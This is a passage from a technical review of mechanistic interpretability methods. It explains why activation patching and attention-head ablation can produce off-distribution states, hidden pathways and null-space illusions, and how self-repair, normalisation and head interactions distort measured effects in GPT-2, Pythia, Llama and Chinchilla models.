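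Replacing a head's output with zeros, a mean or an optimised constant usually gives it a value the model would not produce. Resampling and patching from a real prompt use outputs the model does produce, but they can still create a combination of head outputs that it would not. In indirect object identification, for example, the three Name Movers usually copy the same name. If an experimenter patches one of them from a sentence about other people, that head writes "Alice" while the other two write "Mary".

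Nearly every intervention is off-distribution in this strict sense, so the practical question is whether the new state is close to natural ones. The answer depends on the distance measure and on $D$, since a state that never occurs in sentences about Mary and John may be common in computer code. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. When a patch is supposed to turn an example of class B into one of class A, the result is divergent if it lies outside the set of vectors that real A inputs produce, even if inputs from another class produce it.

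One of their examples gives a misleading result although every number in it is natural. A layer decides by the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and $h_1 = h_2$ on every natural input. The first two terms therefore always cancel, and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ affect the decision. Take a target $(1,1,1,1)$, which scores $1$, and a source $(3,3,-1,-1)$, which scores $-1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the source gives $(1,3,1,1)$, which also scores $-1$. The patch reproduces the source's score exactly, so $h_2$ seems to carry the decision, although in ordinary runs it never influences it. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation unlikely in trained networks, except perhaps where the inputs vary in only a few directions. But if $h_1$ and $h_2$ were the contributions of two heads, resampling one of them would lead to the same mistake.

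Replacing a head's output with one the model does produce doesn't guarantee a small disturbance. Mean ablation moves the output by its distance from the mean, $h(x) - \mu$. Resampling moves it by the difference between two independent outputs, $h(x') - h(x)$, which has twice the variance and is therefore about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) makes this point about whole blocks of an image classifier. Resampling did significantly more damage than the study's standard ablation in seven of the 12 blocks, and significantly less in none. Size matters because patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the clean and the patched activations, a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) summarises.

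### Why patches leave the natural range

Grant and colleagues prove that some divergence is unavoidable when researchers patch individual coordinates. Suppose that the natural activations fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take a source point at the far right of the disc and a target point at the top, and keep the first coordinate of the source and the second of the target:

$$h^{\text{src}} = c + (r, 0), \qquad h^{\text{trg}} = c + (0, r), \qquad \hat{h} = c + (r, r)$$

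$$\lVert \hat{h} - c \rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\, r$$

The patched point lies outside the disc, about 41% further from the centre than the furthest natural point. Each of its coordinates occurs naturally, but the two never occur together.

In any number of dimensions, patching always stays inside the natural set only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. We can build any such combination by starting from a natural vector and patching one coordinate at a time, taking each value from a natural vector that has it. If every patch stays inside the set, so does the resulting combination. Among convex sets, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

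The same argument applies if each coordinate is the whole output of a head. Patching heads would be guaranteed to avoid unnatural combinations only if every combination of the heads' outputs occurred naturally. Heads in one layer read the same residual stream, so there is no reason to expect their outputs to vary independently.

The theorem guarantees that some patches leave the natural set, and the set's shape determines how many do. If natural points are spread evenly over the disc, only about 9% of random source and target pairs give a point outside it. If they all lie on the rim, almost every pair gives a point off the rim.

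### How far real interventions go

Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three common methods, all on language models from the Llama family:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations, to make an example from one group look like the other. They repeated an experiment on how a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity, using 100 contexts.
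- For sparse autoencoders, they compared 2,000 reconstructed activations with natural ones.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a subspace, a set of directions in activation space, whose contents can stand for a variable in a proposed explanation. The experimenter swaps those contents between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. They compared 1,000 activations altered in this way with natural ones.

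Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural activations was larger than the baseline distance between natural samples. This was true even of mean-difference patching, which only adds one fixed vector and often changes the model's behaviour as intended. Grant and colleagues stress that the result establishes that divergence exists but doesn't make the methods invalid.

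These experiments all altered residual stream vectors rather than replacing the output of a whole attention head, so they don't measure how far head ablation moves a model from the activations it normally produces.

Kadem and Zheng give a figure for how much ablation inflates activations in deep models, and credit it to Hase and Bansal. The paper in their reference list is *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021), which studies a different intervention. Hase and colleagues removed words from the input of text classifiers and used the loss of accuracy to judge how unfamiliar the altered text was to the model. That experiment cannot support a figure for the size of internal activations under head ablation, so the citation gives other researchers no grounds to repeat the figure.

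Their argument about why unfamiliar states are a problem does carry over. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but its response to an unfamiliar input may not. If a classifier has only ever seen single words, and an experimenter replaces the word with a "mask" token that never appeared in training, the response depends largely on the model's random starting weights and other training settings. The same applies to a head ablation that puts the model in an unfamiliar state. The usual complaint is that one can't tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input lowered the model's confidence. They reject this complaint because, for a given trained model, the experimenter's change to the input is clearly the cause.

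Hase and colleagues tested this by changing how they trained the classifiers. With ordinary training, accuracy varied by up to about 10 percentage points depending on how they removed words. When they also trained the classifiers on texts with most of the words removed, accuracy on such texts improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost vanished. Much of the original drop in accuracy had therefore come from the classifiers' unfamiliarity with such texts.

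Other interventions seem to keep activations close to normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes experiments on Gemma 3 that added fixed vectors, patched activations or added noise. The altered residual streams had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Natural activations at the same positions varied in length by about as much. Severe damage is therefore unlikely, but even a small change can activate a normally inactive unit.

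### When divergence is harmless

A later layer cannot respond to a change that its weights ignore. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the null-space of $W$ is the set of vectors $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Adding such a vector makes no difference to the result:

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

However strange $h + v$ may be, the layer computes exactly what it would have computed from $h$. Grant and colleagues extend the idea from one matrix to any later part of the network, $\psi$. Its behavioural null-space over a set of activations $X$ contains every change that never alters its output:

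$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in X \,\}$$

Divergence can also be harmless because later layers use only coarse information about a value. Suppose one variable is either low or high, and a second is 1 when the first is low and 5 when it is high. If later layers use only the sign of the second variable, patching in a 1 when the first is high creates a pair that never occurs without patching, but the output stays the same because the sign is still positive.

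Whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim. If $\psi$ includes everything up to the final output, a change in its behavioural null-space cannot mislead anyone about the effect on the output. But the change may still alter an intermediate layer before its effect disappears, which can mislead a researcher who studies that layer. Researchers sometimes make such changes deliberately, for instance to test whether the model ignores them.

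### A silent unit that flips the answer

Grant and colleagues use the term "hidden pathway" for a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states of the relevant kind but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention. Their example is a small network that reads four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, into three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

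$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)$$

$$u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, and the network answers "class A" if it is above zero. Each class has two natural inputs. The average A input is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ and the average B input is $(0, 0, 1, 0.5)$, so mean-difference patching turns B into A by adding

$$\delta = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$$

| Input | Vector | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
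|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but in case 1 the whole score comes from $u_3$, which is zero on all four natural inputs, so the network never uses this unit to recognise class A. Anyone who looks only at the answers will miss this and conclude that $\delta$ captures how the network distinguishes A from B.

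Case 2 is also divergent, since no A input has 0.5 as its fourth number. But its hidden units take exactly the values they have for the first natural A input, so the network computes what it normally would from there on. The two patches are equally far from the average A input and give the same answer, but only one uses a hidden pathway. Checking which units are active distinguishes the patches where distance and behaviour do not, and Grant and colleagues suggest this check as one safeguard.

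Their other safeguard is to move the patched vector to the nearest point among the mixtures of natural A inputs. In this network, that removes the effect in case 1, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused it. But it also removes the effect in case 2, where the patch worked through a unit that the network normally uses, so the check is weaker evidence than it seems. For both patched vectors, the nearest mixture is the average A input, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, and the network gives it a score of zero, which shows that a network may not respond to an average of natural vectors.

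### Changes that appear only in another context

An off-distribution activation can also leave the answer unchanged in every test and change it elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the small network with a number $v$ that comes from the context, and with three outputs:

$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + v - 1$$

The largest output determines the answer, and A wins ties with B. For the patched B input in case 1, $u_3$ is 0.5 and the other two units are zero, so

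$$y_A = 0.25, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = v - 0.5$$

When $v$ is below 0.75, the network outputs A and the patch looks successful. Above 0.75, it outputs C, a class unrelated to the experiment. On natural inputs $u_3$ is always zero, so the output can be C only if $v - 1$ exceeds 0.25, meaning $v$ is above 1.25. Between 0.75 and 1.25, only the patch makes the network output C.

A researcher whose test prompts all have a low $v$ would never notice such a change. Ruling out these changes would require testing every possible context, which is not feasible. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null-space and repeat their interventions in varied contexts. This is another reason to distrust results from attention-head experiments that use a single sentence template.

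### Training interventions to stay closer

For methods that learn where to intervene, it is possible to penalise divergence during training. Grant and colleagues do this for DAS with a counterfactual-latent loss. After a swap, the altered activation $\hat{h}$ should represent a certain combination of variable values. They collect natural activations that have those values, average them to get a target $h_{CL}$, and penalise the distance and the angle between the two:

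$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{CL}}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert\, \lVert h_{CL} \rVert}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\, \mathcal{L}_{CL} + \mathcal{L}_{DAS}$$

The usual loss, $\mathcal{L}_{DAS}$, is lower when swaps produce the predicted behaviour, and $\varepsilon$ sets the weight of the penalty. On a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, small values of $\varepsilon$ reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy (the share of swaps after which the model gave the predicted answer).

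They also tested a version of the loss that applies only to the directions carrying the variables. They trained a small network to classify synthetic activations, which had ten classes arranged on a two-by-five grid and 16 dimensions of noise. The earth mover's distance along the two meaningful dimensions was 0.032 after training on behaviour alone and 0.007 after training on the new loss alone. Accuracy was above 99% in both cases, so it hardly showed the difference.

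Directions from the new loss did transfer better when Grant and colleagues learned them on a tight cluster of classes and applied them to a more widely spaced one, or the reverse. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the other cluster. But the runs used three different training objectives, so part of this correlation may come from the objectives rather than from divergence.

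Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* notes that the loss doesn't target the harmful part of the divergence. The loss also uses an average of natural activations as its target. In the network with three hidden units, averaging the two A inputs would give the vector that the network fails to recognise as A. The method also has little direct use in ordinary head ablation, which has no learned subspace to adjust.

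### Patching one direction inside a component

Hidden pathways are a particular danger when researchers patch only part of a component's activation. They do so because a component may carry several signals at once, and a single direction may isolate one of them. Let $v$ be a vector of length one, and let $p_A = v \cdot \mathrm{act}_A$ and $p_B = v \cdot \mathrm{act}_B$ be the amounts of $v$ in the activations on prompts A and B. Patching from A into B along $v$ replaces one amount with the other and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged:

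$$\mathrm{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \mathrm{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

The patch can change the output only if the two prompts differ along $v$ and moving along $v$ can affect later computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that two unrelated directions can supply these two properties. One direction, $v_{\text{disc}}$, is disconnected: it varies with the prompt but later components ignore it. The other, $v_{\text{dorm}}$, is dormant: it could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts. The sum of the two, rescaled to length one, is

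$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}})$$

Suppose that the activation passes through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, which sends $v_{\text{disc}}$ to zero. Because the prompts differ only along the disconnected part, the patched result is

$$W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{act}_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(v_{\text{disc}} \cdot (\mathrm{act}_A - \mathrm{act}_B)\big)\,W_{\text{out}}\,v_{\text{dorm}}$$

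The patch measures a difference along a direction that cannot affect later layers and applies it along one that can. Patching either direction alone would have no effect.

A network with three hidden units makes this concrete. It copies its input $x$ to the output through

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

Here $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant, and $h_3$ carries the signal. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the sum of the first two directions, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden units from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the experimenter had patched $h_3$, even though $h_3$ still has its old value of 1.

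### Evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in indirect object identification. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-Inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Its output matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so the null space contains at least three quarters of the dimensions of the MLP's activation space.

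They used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each was meant to make the model act as if the order of the two names had been reversed. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates. The table gives the average drop in the logit difference as a share of its original value. A drop above 100% means the model now tends to prefer the wrong name.

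| What the patch replaced | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part the Name Movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

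Patching the single direction in the MLP had a large effect, although patching the whole activation slightly helped the model. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot reach the output on its own. The residual stream direction kept nearly all its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the corresponding part. It was also similar to the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the names (cosine similarity 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions).

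Their strongest evidence that the MLP result is misleading comes from an MLP with random weights. They found that patching a direction in it also altered the model's behaviour, with an even larger effect. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the success of such a patch doesn't show that the layer has a role in the task.

They expect the problem in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the signal as it passes, so the MLP's activations usually vary with the signal. Its output matrix can write in nearly any direction, including the one that carries the signal. These two properties are enough to construct a misleading patch.

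The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's null-space part or patched the whole activation. They link this to ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by slightly editing one MLP's weights. Earlier work found that ROME succeeds even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that over a wide range of middle layers, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to a one-direction intervention that relies on the null space. A ROME edit can therefore work by opening a new pathway, so its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

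### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Natural activations generally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction will usually have a null-space part. Wu and colleagues regard the effects as facts about the geometry of the network's representations, which a good method should discover.

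Wu and colleagues support this with the three-unit network. The correct direction is $(0,0,1)$, and removing its null-space part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 along that vector gives an output of 1.8, so the correct direction keeps only 20% of its effect and fails Makelov and colleagues' test. But Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a vector of length one, and this one is shorter. Rescaling it to length one gives an output of 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example it removes the discrepancy.

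Their broader criticism of the test still holds, though, because in this network the test cannot identify the correct direction with or without rescaling. With rescaling, the misleading direction also gives 5. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct direction does. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction between the two directions is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer's axes swaps their roles. They argue that in a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of components with different functions, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

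Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments, reading the 4.2% of flipped answers as a failure to find any structure. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. GPT-2 small starts much further from even odds, at about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% drop in the logit difference leaves roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts the odds this much would matter even if it flipped few answers on its own.

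The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues note, such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and it would probably not work for other facts.

The two groups agree about where GPT-2 small represents the order of the names. In Wu and colleagues' own search, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 produced the predicted answer in 70% of swaps, while a direction in the MLP did so in 4%. The groups disagree about how to interpret a patch that works in a place the model may not normally use. The patch in the MLP is a real discovery about which changes can control the output, but the random-weight experiment and the patch of the whole activation are good reasons to discount it as evidence of what that MLP does on ordinary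 prompts.

Makelov and colleagues consider one other reading, in which the MLP contains two meaningful signals that normally cancel and the patch changes only one. This is mathematically the same situation, because the sum and the difference of a disconnected and a dormant direction both vary with the prompt and have equal and opposite effects on the output. They think this reading is less likely because they doubt that strong signals cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. The random MLP also shows that a misleading patch doesn't require learned signals.

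Patching a whole head cannot separate two parts of that head's output, so it avoids the original form of this illusion. But each head's output is only part of what its layer writes. If the outputs of two heads normally cancel, replacing one means the other is no longer canceled, and the experiment shows an effect that neither head has on ordinary prompts. The change is also unlikely to fall within the null-space of later heads' query weights. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8 that has no effect on any later head's queries, so nearly any unusual value that a head writes there can affect where some later head attends.

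## How other components change a head's measured effect

When ablating a head changes where later heads attend, it also changes what they write. These changes can hide most of the ablated head's contribution. Other heads influence the measured effect even if their behavior stays the same, because a task may need either one of two heads, or may need both.

### Self-repair

Self-repair is the share of an ablated component's effect that later components make up. Rushing and Nanda calculate it from the logit of the correct next token, as the total effect of the ablation minus its direct effect:

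$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Compensation gives a positive number for a head that normally raises the correct logit and a negative number for one that lowers it. If the number is negative for a head that normally raises the logit, later components worked worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to illustrate two ways that ablating a component can have zero total effect. A component writes $x$, which normally equals $u$, and a later component adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. In the first case, $f = -x$, so the later component always cancels $x$, and $y$ is zero with or without the ablation. In the second, $f$ is zero while $x = u$ but becomes $u$ when $x$ is ablated, so $y$ stays at $u$ and the output still contains what $x$ normally supplies.

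### Backup heads and suppressing heads

The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, where knocking out all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching with these heads knocked out and chose the eight heads with the largest direct effects as Backup Name Movers. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like Name Movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one copied the subject of the last clause.

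Part of the compensation comes from the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which push down a name that the model is already predicting. Once the Name Movers are gone, there is little left to push down. The right name loses a boost but also escapes a penalty. *Copy Suppression* measured how much of the repair this explains. Let $x_c$ be the direct contribution of a later component $c$ to the logit difference before the ablation, and $y_c$ its contribution afterwards. The component's share of the repair is

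$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all components after the Name Movers. By this measure, *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the repair to the two negative heads.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, re-examined the backup heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, patching in outputs from sentences with three different names. Three of the four heads that most resemble Name Movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had almost the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working. The difference was at most 0.02. Other heads changed much more. In the table, a positive number means that the head helps the model prefer the right name:

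| Head | Effect with Name Movers intact | Effect with Name Movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 (negative) | −1.25 | +0.27 |
| 11.2 (backup) | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 10.2 (backup) | +0.05 | +0.31 |

The biggest changes occur in heads that work against the right answer while the Name Movers are intact. Head 10.2 fits the description of a backup that starts working when the main heads fail, but much of the repair looks more like other heads no longer working against the right answer. The comparison with Wang and colleagues is not exact because they selected heads by direct effect and used mean ablation, whereas these figures are total effects, measured by replacing head outputs with those from corrupted prompts.

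### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and named it the Hydra effect. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured every later layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer.

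In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, while other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which usually lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was a middle one, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Later attention layers contributed more of the response when the ablated layer was early, but when it was layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

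Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so these figures do not show how much repair follows the loss of one head. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, in models ranging from GPT-2 small and the Pythia family to Llama-7B. They resampled each head's output and looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but on average it made up for only part of the lost effect.

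In Pythia-410M, how much other components repaired the loss of one head varied enormously from token to token, so no single percentage describes it. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, and the model predicted the right token better without the head. Head 20.14 had large direct effects, but these had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. They call this anti-erasure, and a few neurons often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the strongest repairing neuron compensated for at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined.

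The neurons responsible for repair change with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. Many other neurons also shifted slightly, in directions that partly cancelled. A list of "repair neurons" from one set of prompts would therefore be a poor guide to which neurons produce the repair on another set.

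### Repair by normalisation alone

A logit can recover even if no later head or neuron changes its output. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Leaving out constant factors, suppose that a head writes $(6,0)$ and everything else writes $(0,8)$:

$$\frac{(6,8)}{\sqrt{6^2+8^2}} = (0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad \frac{(0,8)}{\sqrt{0^2+8^2}} = (0,\ 1.0)$$

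Removing the head raises the second coordinate from 0.8 to 1.0, although the other components' outputs don't change. If the right token's logit is the sum of the two coordinates, the logit falls from 1.4 to 1.0. The head's direct effect was 0.6, so self-repair is $-0.4 - (-0.6) = 0.2$, a third of the head's contribution.

Removing the head can even raise the logit. If the logit is one tenth of the first coordinate plus the second coordinate, the head contributes 0.06 to it, but removing the head raises it from 0.86 to 1.0.

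Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for a head with nothing after it but the normalisation. With $S$ as the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ as the divisor afterwards,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

In the example where the logit is the plain sum, $S = 10$ and $S' = 8$, which gives $0.25 \times 1.4 - 1.25 \times 0.6 = -0.4$. The divisor usually shrinks because a head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, particularly when several components predict the same token.

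They checked this on one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, again on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation's divisor shrank on 90.66% of tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. In this model, a layer's attention heads and MLP take the same input in parallel, so only the normalisation follows a last-layer head. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where that head's direct effect was positive.

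Small changes in the divisor matter. With a ratio of 1.02, rescaling widens the gap between two tokens whose logits differ by 10 by 0.2. Across many layers and models, normalisation made up around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme ratios from dominating the average. Apart from any constant bias, the final rescaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it can distort a logit difference but cannot change which token ranks first, and therefore does not affect accuracy.

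### Function or by-product?

Language models do not lose heads in ordinary use, so capacity reserved for coping with a lost head would be wasted. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small learned to tolerate such losses because it was trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout cannot be the general explanation, since their model was trained without it. They conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break a component during training, which would favor networks that can work without that component.

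Two of the mechanisms can be explained without assuming that they exist to repair damage. Repair by normalisation is an arithmetic consequence of the intervention. The negative heads curb overconfident copying on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, lowering the logit of "love" leaves more probability for "war". The negative heads' response to missing Name Movers follows from this function.

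The backup heads are harder to explain. Rushing and Nanda consider the iterative inference hypothesis, which says that each layer reduces the remaining error in the prediction held in the residual stream. On this hypothesis, an early component signals that a name is needed, and the first head able to supply one does so and clears the signal. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it.

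Several observations fit the hypothesis. The backup heads copy names on some ordinary text, and they also start copying names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda added three times one head's output to that head's own input. The head's direct effect then fell, as expected if its output includes a signal that the work is finished. But they also report informally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, so the hypothesis probably covers only some kinds of work.

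If this explanation is right for the backup heads, their response is learned behaviour, though not learned for the sake of repair. Some natural text also activates them, unlike a pathway that only an intervention can activate. The small total effect of the Name Movers would then reflect a real overlap in what GPT-2 small's heads can do. A small total effect is not evidence of such overlap when normalisation causes the compensation.

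Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about the narrower task of finding which heads belong to a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they may still rank highest even when their effects are underestimated by a large fraction. Heads near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified, because the amount of repair varies between heads.

### Interchangeable and jointly required heads

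Two heads can hide each other's importance without either changing its output. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if the corresponding head is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and let the effect of an ablation be the drop in the readout $Y$:

| | Interchangeable heads, $Y = \max(a,b)$ | Jointly required heads, $Y = ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Y$ with both intact | 1 | 1 |
| $Y$ with either one ablated | 1 | 0 |
| $Y$ with both ablated | 0 | 0 |
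| Sum of the two single effects | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of ablating both | 1 | 1 |

If the heads are interchangeable, ablating them one at a time finds nothing, although the behaviour depends entirely on the pair. If the model needs both, each ablation destroys the whole behaviour, and the single effects add up to twice the drop that is possible. The difference between the joint effect and the sum is the interaction:

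$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

The interaction is $+1$ for the interchangeable heads and $-1$ for the jointly required ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating any group of components is the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more components in the group. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets, so measuring every interaction is infeasible.

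In the circuit for indirect object identification, all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and an upstream Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head had a negative interaction, as one would expect of successive steps in a chain.

Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when it is ablated, which a single importance score would not show.

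Interactions also explain why noising and denoising can rank heads differently. Putting the clean output of Name Mover 9.9 into a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head. Putting its corrupted output into a clean run lowered it by only 0.294, which ranked the head twelfth. Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads showed the opposite pattern. Their clean outputs had almost no effect in a corrupted run, where the other heads had no repeated name to process.

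Across all heads, the noising and denoising rankings had a correlation of 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.919. Agreement between noising and denoising may therefore reflect only the similarity of the prompts, so it does not establish that the heads act independently.

Redundancy also affects how one should judge a proposed circuit. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, and either can produce the answer. A researcher who finds one of them has a circuit that performs perfectly by itself but omits half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit $C$, removing $K$ should have a similar effect on the circuit and on the full model $M$:

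$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right| \approx 0$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference. The circuit did well in tests that removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But another test built up $K$ one head at a time, always adding the head that most increased the gap between the circuit and the full model. It found a set with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. With that set removed, the full model could still do much that the circuit could not, so the 26 heads were not the whole mechanism.

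### From pruning to fitting all heads at once

Michel and colleagues found in 2019 that most of BERT's heads could be removed individually, which suggested that many heads do little. Voita and colleagues drew a similar conclusion that year in a paper subtitled "Specialized Heads Do the Heavy Lifting, the Rest Can Be Pruned". Pruning permanently removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller. It can show how few heads are enough, but not that the removed heads did nothing, because a useful head can also be removed safely if another component can do its job.

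Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fit a setting for all heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, freeze the model's weights, and adjust all the gates by gradient descent so that the model predicts the target text as well as possible. A gate may end up near 1 because the task needs the head, or simply because nothing pushed the gate down. To tell these cases apart, they start from a common initial fit and continue it twice, minimising

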